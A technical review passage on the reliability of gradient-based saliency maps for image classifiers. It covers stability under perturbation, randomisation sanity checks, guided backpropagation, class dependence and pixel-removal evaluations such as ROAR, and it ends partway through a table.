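Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the stability of pixel rankings on 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 of its 255 levels, which is hard to notice. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

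The maps were still related, since 1,000 pixels are about 2% of an image and chance alone would give an overlap of about 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise changed the maps locally but left their overall shape much the same. Those local changes still matter for a mask built from the highest-ranked pixels.

Deliberate changes did more damage. The attack changed an image in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to alter the map as much as possible. It kept the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit and left the predicted class the same. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the highlighted region to a cloud above the truck. Because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's scores are zero almost everywhere, Ghorbani and colleagues computed the steps with SoftPlus instead of ReLU. The resulting images also altered the original network's maps.

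Part of the explanation lies in the number of pixels. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. For the simplest curved model, s = g(w · x), the relative change in every entry of the gradient is

(w · δ) g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

Suppose w has length one and spreads its weight equally over 150,528 inputs. If δ changes every input by ε in a random direction, w · δ is typically about ε. If the directions match the signs of w, it is 388ε. An attacker can therefore have a large effect by changing each input very little. But in this model every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels stays the same. An attack can change the ranking only if the network has several hidden units that respond differently.

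Ghorbani and colleagues think the gradient correctly describes how the network responds at each of the two images, and that the responses really are different, so they don't consider the saliency methods broken. This seems right, and it limits what any improvement to the map can achieve, because a faithful map of an erratic network will also be erratic.

### Shifts that change nothing

The constant-shift experiment by Kindermans and colleagues tests for a different kind of instability, in which neither the picture nor the network's behaviour changes. Shifting the inputs and adjusting the first layer to compensate gives two networks with identical gradients, as in the earlier MNIST example, so ordinary sign and magnitude masks pass this test.

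Integrated Gradients passes or fails depending on its baseline. When the shift was the same for every pixel, a baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks. A baseline set to the darkest value in the shifted data gave the same map for both, because the baseline shifted with the images. Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines when the shift was a checkerboard pattern. SmoothGrad has the same problem if the method it averages does.

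Shifting the input can make a gradient × input map show a chosen picture. If the gradient is g and the shift is m, the map's value at pixel i is g_i (x_i + m_i). Setting m_i = ŝ_i/g_i − x_i produces any chosen value ŝ_i, provided that g_i isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the picture.

It is safer to choose a baseline or fill as an actual picture, such as a black or blurred one, before preprocessing than as a number afterwards. If the baseline goes through the same preprocessing as the image, a shift doesn't change the difference between them, so the Integrated Gradients map stays the same.

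### Smoother activations and adversarial training

Averaging leaves the network alone, at the price of dozens of extra passes for every image. The alternatives change the network itself.

Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus makes the gradient change gradually where ReLU would make it jump. If a unit's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1, while that of SoftPlus with β = 10 moves only from 0.475 to 0.525. The change need not reduce accuracy. When Ghorbani and colleagues retrained a small CIFAR-10 network with SoftPlus, its accuracy stayed at 73%. But a sharp SoftPlus (one with a large β) smooths very little, and switching to a gentle one without retraining alters the function being explained. Max-pooling still adds its own jumps. SoftPlus also doesn't prevent variation between training runs. Woerl and colleagues used it in their VGG19 and found even more noise than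 in the ResNet-18.

Adversarial training teaches a network on images that have been altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst alteration raises the loss ℓ by approximately

ε Σ_i |∂ℓ/∂x_i|

so the training in effect penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. A network can reduce that sum by no longer responding to weak clues in the background. Kim and colleagues cite several reports that adversarially trained networks have much cleaner gradient maps, and these maps often resemble the object. They take this as support for their view that ordinary networks fail to drop irrelevant features.

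Bhusal and Alam (2026) found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when the image changed slightly. However, it could also make them less stable relative to the output, so that a map changed although the prediction stayed the same and the class scores barely moved. Smoothing the feature maps during training as well improved both kinds of stability on three datasets. The 65 participants in a study also found the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy, although their trust isn't evidence that a map describes the network correctly.

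Adversarial training also takes extra computation to find the altered images, and it often lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. As with saliency guided training, the cleaner map describes only the newly trained network, not one already in use.

### Vision transformers

Standard vision transformers have no max-pooling, so they lack one source of noise. This probably explains why FORGrad raised the plain gradient's score on the ViT only from 0.09 to 0.10. The low starting score suggests that transformer gradients have other problems, and recent measurements support this.

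*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) measured how many pixels provably keep their place inside or outside a mask when the image changes by up to a given amount. Gradient-based methods did about as badly on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, as on convolutional networks. RISE did well on both, but Muzellec and colleagues found that it took about a thousand times as long as the plain gradient on a ViT.

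Results for one kind of network may not carry over to another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), the instability score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was 0.19 on a ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies, scored 73.5 on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. *Does Explainability Transfer?* suggests that noise pushes patches across the edges of these windows, which seems unlikely because noise changes a patch's values, not its position. Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, was very stable on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat, and a flat map can be stable without showing which pixels to mask.

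Training can improve the maps somewhat. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained transformers to give consistent maps when an image is flipped or otherwise transformed. This nearly doubled the stability score (higher is better) of ViT-B/16, from 0.14 to 0.27, and raised that of the larger ViT-L/16 from 0.15 to 0.23. It also slightly reduced accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that training ViT-B/16 with a higher learning rate concentrated the maps in smaller regions but made training less stable.

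## Whether the mask depends on the model and the class

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a classifier, and its output can look very much like a saliency map. Retraining the network wouldn't change that output, so it can't explain anything the network learned. A mask should therefore at least change when random weights replace the network's learned ones and when a different class is being explained. A mask that passes both tests can still be wrong, but one that fails either can't show why the network preferred one class to another.

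### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the first requirement in two ways. In the weight test, they reset a trained network's last layer to random values, then the layer before it, and so on down to the first. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They also reset single layers while leaving the others trained.

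In the label test, a second network was trained on the same images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise them. It got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that reflects the real connection between images and labels should look different for this network than for the first.

They used Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, stayed nearly the same however many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also stayed nearly the same. After label shuffling, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of an MNIST digit.

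For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar because of the pixel values, and a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of random layers. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and two unrelated networks have gradients of (1, −2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −2, 1). The products are (0, 0, 0.9, −0.8) and (0, 0, −1.8, 0.8). The nonzero products have opposite signs, but with absolute values both maps are blank on the black pixels and bright on the others.

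On Inception v3, the signed correlation for the plain gradient fell in the same way, which is good evidence that a sign mask depends on the weights. If two gradients are unrelated and each is positive at half of the pixels, their sign masks agree at about half of the pixels. The masked photographs could still look alike, because a picture stays recognizable under almost any mask that keeps a scattered half of it, so looking at the masked image is a poor way to check the mask.

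Even the plain gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. It changes at edges, where the pattern of active ReLUs changes.

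### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. For a ReLU with input y and an arriving gradient R, the two rules are

Ordinary: pass R if y > 0, otherwise 0

Guided: pass R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The guided rule drops every negative gradient on its way to the pixels, which produces much cleaner pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why these pictures resemble the input. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. For a small image patch y, the ordinary gradient is

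Σ_i V_i w_i, over the filters with w_i · y > 0

where w_i is a filter and V_i is the weight that connects its output to the class score. About half of the V_i are negative, so with many filters the terms largely cancel and leave noise.

The guided rule removes the terms with negative V_i. The remaining sum is a positively weighted average of filters that responded to the patch. A random filter responds only if it points at least slightly in the patch's direction, so averaging many of them cancels their differences and leaves that shared direction. If the filter entries are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation c, the average responding filter is

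c √(2/π) × y / ‖y‖

This is the patch itself, rescaled to a standard length. Adding up the patches approximately rebuilds the picture. The choice of class makes almost no difference, because it only changes the random positive weights in the average.

Small filters matter because a small patch contains few numbers, so a moderate number of filters can reproduce it. Nie and colleagues got a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, but only noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units.

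In a trained network, the recovery is partial. The convolutional layers block patches that lack the patterns they detect, such as edges, so some of the background disappears. This makes the map look more selective, but the same filtering applies to every class. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's convolutional layers and randomised only the later ones, the guided map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

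### Keeping only positive gradients inside the network

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when a method uses only positive gradients. It compares methods that remove or reverse negative values inside VGG-16 with versions that don't.

For each photograph in PASCAL VOC 2007, they made one map for the class with the highest score and another for the class with the lowest. They measured the correlation between the two maps, a test that Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *There and Back Again*. A correlation near 1 means the method gives nearly the same map for both classes.

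They also used the Pointing Game, in which a map's highest point has to fall on the right object, on photographs containing several kinds of object. The usual version makes a map for each class present, while their restricted version always uses the map for the top class. With two objects in each photograph, a perfect method would score 100% in the usual version and 50% in the restricted one, while a method that always points at the same object would score 50% in both. The size of the drop between the two versions therefore matters more than either score alone.

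| Method | Treatment of negative values | Correlation between class maps | Pointing Game | Restricted Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | keeps them when adding up features | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | drops negative gradients | 0.37 | 66.2% | 54.1% |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | makes them positive | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Plain gradient | keeps them | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
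| Guided backpropagation | drops negative gradients | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RectGrad | drops negative and small products | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Modified RectGrad | drops only small products | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |

Grad-CAM's score falls by 25 points in the restricted game, but by only 2 points with absolute values. Guided backpropagation and RectGrad each lose about 1 point. RectGrad's clean maps, which did well in the earlier noise tests, therefore contain very little information about which class the network chose. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among units layer by layer, follows the same pattern. Its correlation is 0.99 with a rule that uses only positive contributions and 0.59 with one that uses both signs.

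Khakzar and colleagues use "positive aggregation" for both dropping negative values and making them positive, but the two operations differ. The increase from 0.03 to 0.69 came from taking absolute values, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients, but it also weights the remaining ones differently from Grad-CAM, so the increase to 0.37 isn't due to the sign rule alone. Guided backpropagation gives the clearest comparison, because removing its sign rule leaves exactly the plain gradient.

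A low correlation alone doesn't prove that a map follows the class. When Khakzar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ to an earlier block of layers, the correlation was only 0.23, but the method scored 36.3% in the usual game and 37.1% in the restricted one. Its maps differed between classes but often missed the right objects.

When the weight randomisation test was repeated on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps from guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive rule for relevance propagation barely changed, while the maps from versions of these methods without their filters did change.

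### Thresholding the finished gradient

A sign mask discards negative values only once, after the ordinary gradient has reached the pixels. Khakzar and colleagues didn't test this. The difference matters because evidence for and against a class can cancel on the way back through the network. A small network with two pixels shows how:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

s_A = h₁ − h₂ and s_B = h₂ − h₁

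When both pixels are positive, both ReLUs are on. The gradient is (2 − 1, 1 − 2) = (1, −1) for class A and (−1, 1) for class B, so a sign mask keeps pixel 1 for A and pixel 2 for B. Guided backpropagation drops the negative path from each score and gives (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B. These values are all positive, so a threshold at zero keeps both pixels for both classes.

The absolute gradient is (1, 1) for both classes, so a magnitude mask is also the same for both. In this example, a mask that uses the sign of the final gradient depends on the class, but filtering by sign earlier removes that dependence.

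The published correlations can't show how well sign masks work on photographs. Khakzar and colleagues compared the maps using histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in small areas. The usual form of this measure ignores whether an edge runs from dark to light or light to dark, so a map and its exact negative would count as identical. Two opposite sign masks could therefore appear very similar.

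Still, the plain gradient is a weak basis for a mask. Its Pointing Game score fell by less than 8 points in the restricted version, and Khakzar and colleagues noticed that the gradient seemed to ignore the class on many images.

### Changing the mask without changing a prediction

A sign mask can also change when every prediction stays the same. Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every class score. The new probability of class c is

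exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

because the factor exp(g) cancels. The probabilities are unchanged for every image, but the gradient of each score becomes

∇S_c + ∇g

Srinivas and Fleuret use this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* to show that a single score's gradient can be almost anything. For example, suppose every score gradient lies between −1 and 1. We can choose any set of pixels and let g be a weighted sum of the pixel values, with a weight of 2 on the chosen pixels and −2 on the rest. A sign mask then selects exactly those pixels for every image and class. Magnitude masks can be manipulated in a similar way.

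In the earlier three-class example, brightening a pixel changed the scores at rates of 1, 3 and 0. If g falls at a rate of 2, the rates become −1, 1 and −2. A mask based on the first score now drops the pixel instead of keeping it, but the first class's probability still falls at the same rate.

Comparing classes removes this freedom. The difference between two score gradients is

(∇S_a + ∇g) − (∇S_b + ∇g) = ∇S_a − ∇S_b

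∇g also cancels in the earlier formula for the probability gradient, because the weights P_k add up to 1:

∇P_c = P_c [∇S_c + ∇g − Σ_k P_k (∇S_k + ∇g)] = P_c [∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k]

The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient doesn't change either. The choice of pixels in an active map also stays the same, because adding the same amount to every class's gradient doesn't change which class has the largest one.

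*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, but its score-based maps from the last convolutional layer highlight the upper left corner for every class. The probability-based maps are unchanged. The alteration was deliberate, but Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities and very different score gradients. The classification loss can't prevent this, because it has the same value for both networks.

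In practice, score gradients usually have some recognisable structure, and Srinivas and Fleuret asked why. They noted that exp(S_c), after rescaling, can serve as a model of how likely an image is to occur together with class c. If the classes are equally common, the score gradient is the direction that most quickly makes the image more typical of that class. They hypothesised that gradients look meaningful when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

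To test this, they added a training penalty that brings the two closer. On CIFAR-100, the penalty made a ResNet-18's gradients more structured and better at explaining its predictions, while reducing the match had the opposite effect. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The result suggests that a score gradient partly shows what images of a class look like, including features shared with other classes, and not only what separates one class from another.

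Srinivas and Fleuret also show that, even with probabilities, the loss gradient can change greatly when the loss barely changes. For instance, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1.

Experiments don't clearly favour either scores or probabilities for plain gradients. In the planted-pattern tests by Yang and colleagues, the better choice for gradient methods varied between settings. Scores located the patterns better. The cancellation of g is a reason to prefer probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee a better-looking or more accurate map.

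### Making the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compared classes in a different way. They noticed that the gradient × input maps for different MNIST digits all showed the digit in the picture, whichever class they explained. Their method, Competitive Gradient × Input, computes a map for every class and keeps a pixel's value for the chosen class in only two cases:

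1. The value is positive and higher than the pixel's value for every other class.
2. The value is negative and lower than the pixel's value for every other class.

All other pixels become zero. If a pixel has values of 3, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C, it appears in the map for A but not in the map for B.

In a network with random weights, each class is about equally likely to have the highest or lowest value at a pixel. If the values for k classes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that a pixel stays in the map is

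2(1 − 2^−k) / k

With 1,000 classes this is 0.2%, so the map is almost blank. Gupta and Arora showed that randomising any one layer of VGG-19 made a bird vanish from the competitive map but left it visible in the ordinary gradient × input map. The outline of a digit also disappeared from the competitive map when they trained a network on shuffled labels.

Blank maps from random networks are weak evidence that the maps from trained networks are right, because the number of classes largely guarantees that the random networks' maps will be blank. The formula gives 20% with ten classes and 75% with two, so competition would have much less effect in a medical classifier that only separates healthy from ill.

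Gupta and Arora argue that, in a trained network, competition leaves enough pixels because the chosen class's score is often two to four times as high as the others. The values in a gradient × input map add up to roughly the score, so the winning class should have higher values at many pixels. They add that if each class concentrates its values on a fifth of the pixels, two classes compete at only about 4% of them. But that estimate covers only one rival. If there were 999 rivals, each concentrated on a fifth of the pixels unrelated to the others, nearly every pixel would have at least one rival competing for it.

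The score shift can also still change the method's mask. If g lowers each of the three values above by 5, they become −2, −4 and −5. Class A still has the highest value, but the rule removes the pixel because that value is now negative and not the lowest. Keeping a pixel whenever the chosen class has the highest value would avoid this.

Gupta and Arora judged their maps by eye and gave no scores for how well the maps identified important pixels. They also tried gradients of the probabilities, which "did not yield good methods."

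### Objections to the randomisation tests

These tests are now commonly required. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomisation to a vision transformer called HiT and interprets the low similarity between maps as a sign that they show what the model sees, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

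Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can make a good method fail these checks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should depend on the digit, and a random network may highlight it too. The maps will then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly.

They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from a chosen group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the espresso in the trained network, but highlighted both photographs in a network with random weights.

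Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the model. This is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because training can change which patches the convolutional layers let through. But dependence on the model doesn't show that the map changes with the class within one network, where guided backpropagation did worst. Yona and Greenfeld accept the basic requirement but suggest that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

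Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The first is that a method that drew a new random mask for every network would get an excellent score, because common similarity measures are lowest when two maps are unrelated. Gradients are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods. Random masks would also differ between classes, but they would do badly in the Pointing Game, which makes that game a useful second check.

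The second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, changing the upper layers can't make the lake matter, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. With random weights, a group of activations has at most about a 3% chance of making a larger positive contribution than a group of the same size whose activations are all ten times stronger. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal past a randomised layer that the class scores still correlated with the original ones.

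Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients when they blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation could still be ignoring the class, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map of the most prominent object will usually mark what supports the top class. On a photograph of a dog beside a person, the same map could be wrong for one of them. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have any effect, not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

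In response, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing networks, and randomises the network's layers from the first upwards. Gradient methods lost some of their advantage, but the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So noise in the individual maps explains only part of the difference.

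Their Efficient version avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A random network should give a less informative map, so a faithful method should have a positive score. For example, an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. This version suits continuous maps better than finished masks, because a mask that keeps half of the pixels has the same histogram whichever half it keeps. Its score would be zero even if randomisation made it keep the other half.

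## Testing a mask by removing pixels

A mask can depend on both the network's weights and the chosen class and still mark the wrong pixels. The usual test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the prediction gets. This requires no human annotations, but holes anywhere in an image can make the prediction worse, so a bad ranking can look like a good one.

### Deletion and insertion

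The deletion score in the earlier comparisons is the area under a curve of class probability, or of accuracy over many images, plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, starting with those ranked most important. If the probability of "labrador" is 0.9 for the whole photograph and falls to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the program removes each quarter of the pixels, the area is about 0.34. Lower scores are better. A ranking that lowered the probability to 0.1 after the first quarter, with no further drop until the last quarter was removed, would score about 0.19.

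The insertion score reverses the process, starting from an image made entirely of fill, so a larger area is better.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out a problem with both tests. The network was trained only on whole photographs, so its output may change because none of its training images had missing pixels. Insertion has this problem too, since an image with a tenth of its pixels restored is still nine tenths fill.

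### ROAR

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

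Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

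Lower accuracy means a better ranking, because the removed pixels were ones the new network needed. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap. The Sobel filter is an edge detector that doesn't use the network.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
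| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The gradient did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap, where the new networks reached 65.02% accuracy, close to the 66.65% for untouched photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients, both did far better.

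The sign of the gradient probably explains much of the poor result. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, so removing the top 90% left the tenth with the most negative gradients. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. On ImageNet, newly trained networks reached 67.63% accuracy with the most positive tenth, 66.75% with the most negative tenth and about 63.6% with a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were more informative than average, so a rule that keeps only one end discards informative pixels. Squaring the gradient, which ranks pixels the same way as taking its absolute value, made the ranking slightly better than random.

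### What retraining measures

ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the altered images, which can differ from what the original network used. The same paper illustrates this with an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, but all 16 contained a shared source of noise. Removing the 12 uninformative features quickly reduced the original linear model's accuracy, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed too. Hooker and colleagues considered this a success for ROAR, because a ranking that puts uninformative features first is bad.

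But the original model did use those features. Suppose one feature is z + η and another is η, where z is a signal and η is noise. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers z exactly. The second feature carries no information about the label by itself, but replacing it with zero leaves the noise in the result. In the artificial dataset, a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. A map that marked the other 12 as important could therefore have described the original model accurately, and ROAR would still have given it a lower score.

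Redundancy is a related problem, especially in photographs, where a missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. Removing scattered pixels leaves a coarse version of the whole picture, but removing a solid region can erase a whole object, as SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to do. Keeping only VarGrad's top tenth of pixels gave 53.38% accuracy on ImageNet, about ten points lower than keeping a random tenth, so VarGrad's ranking was the best for choosing which pixels to remove but a poor one for choosing which to keep.

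*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. The retraining experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* fits this. When pixels were selected using Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall until 70% of each image's pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, but the two performed similarly once InputIBA's maps were smoothed.

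ROAR is also expensive. Hooker and colleagues' experiments used 540 altered datasets with five networks for each, or 2,700 training runs.

### Three results for one ranking

Ismail and colleagues compared three versions of the test on MNIST in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. In each version, they removed the most salient pixels from the digits. They replaced them with black in the first version and with the average pixel value in the other two, and in the third they also retrained the network. The three accuracy curves differed, even though the pixel ranking and the original network were the same.

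They treated the black version as the ground truth because black is the digits' natural background. Neither alternative matched it, so they argued that removal tests may be unreliable unless one knows what an uninformative pixel looks like, which nobody knows for most photographs.

Black pixels can be informative even in MNIST. The hole in a zero, for example, is evidence that is already black, so filling it with black can't remove it. The experiment shows that the choice of test can change the result, but it doesn't establish which of the three curves is right.

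### What a network sees in the holes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. As they removed more squares, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image removed, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant squares first.

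A deletion test can be useless for comparing maps. Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, which scores regions of an image by hiding random combinations of them. They removed the top-ranked squares from images given to a ResNet-50, using the model's own maps, maps from a second ResNet-50, maps from a vision transformer, and random maps. The predictions changed at about the same rate in all four cases.

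A vision transformer avoids this problem because one can leave a patch out of its input instead of painting over it. With this change, the transformer's own maps clearly outperform the other three. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise shows masked images that transformers classified correctly after discarding patches, while a ResNet-50 assigned them to plausible but wrong classes.

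Leaving out patches doesn't help with a sign mask, which may keep one pixel and remove the next. The remaining patches also encode their positions, so the transformer could in principle still infer the shape of the gap.

Jain and colleagues instead trained the ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out in each image. The deletion test could then distinguish the network's own maps from random ones. Unlike ROAR, this method requires only one extra network, however many maps are compared.

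### Layer masking

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, a way to make an existing convolutional network ignore part of an image. It passes the mask through the network along with the image.

Before each convolution, the method fills a narrow band around the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values. A hidden position whose visible neighbours are 4, 6 and 8 gets the value 6. This avoids a sharp artificial edge that the network's filters would detect. After the convolution, a position stays visible if any of the values that went into it were visible, and the method sets all other positions to zero. When the network averages each feature over the image at the end, the method divides the result by the fraction of the image that is visible. If a quarter of the image is visible and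 a feature has a value of 8 there and zero elsewhere, its average is 8 instead of 2.

A ResNet-50 using layer masking still classified over 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly after half of each image was removed in random squares. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as 16 × 16 squares are removed in three different orders. Existing saliency maps determined which squares were important.

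| Treatment of removed squares | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey fill, removing random squares did more damage than removing the important ones first. In a deletion test, random choice would therefore have looked like the better guide to importance. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze or crossword, whereas important squares tend to form a solid region. With layer masking, removing the important squares first did more damage, as expected.

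The outline of a mask can also reveal what it hides, as when a black shape in the form of sunglasses still suggests sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared masks that exactly covered an object with the same masks cut into four pieces and rearranged. Layer masking depended least on the outline. Black fill also caused other errors, such as a prairie grouse being classified as a black grouse. Training a ResNet-50 with grey patches made it much less sensitive to the fill colour, but it still seemed to use the outline for some classes, including sunglasses.

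These tests used squares and larger segments, and layer masking may help little when the masked pixels are scattered. If a sign mask keeps each pixel independently with probability one half, the chance that all nine pixels under a 3 × 3 filter are hidden is 1 in 512. After one layer, nearly every position would count as visible and averages of neighbouring pixels would fill the holes, so the result would be close to an ordinary blur fill.

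### Classifying digits from two pixels

In all the tests so far, masking is expected to reduce accuracy. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) found masks that increased it. They trained five small networks to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, then computed the gradient of the loss for each test image using its correct label. They ranked pixels by the signed gradient, its absolute value, and gradient × input.

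The signed ranking put pixels with the most negative loss gradients first, so it favoured pixels where a slight increase in value would raise the correct class's probability. The table gives the accuracy after replacing pixels with the dataset's average value, a dark grey. In the last row, only 2 of the 784 pixels keep their original values.

| Pixels removed | Random | Absolute, lowest first | Signed, lowest first | × input, lowest first | Absolute, highest first | Signed, highest first | × input, highest first |
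|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 74.1% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% |
| 90% | 94.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 34.8% | 20.4% |
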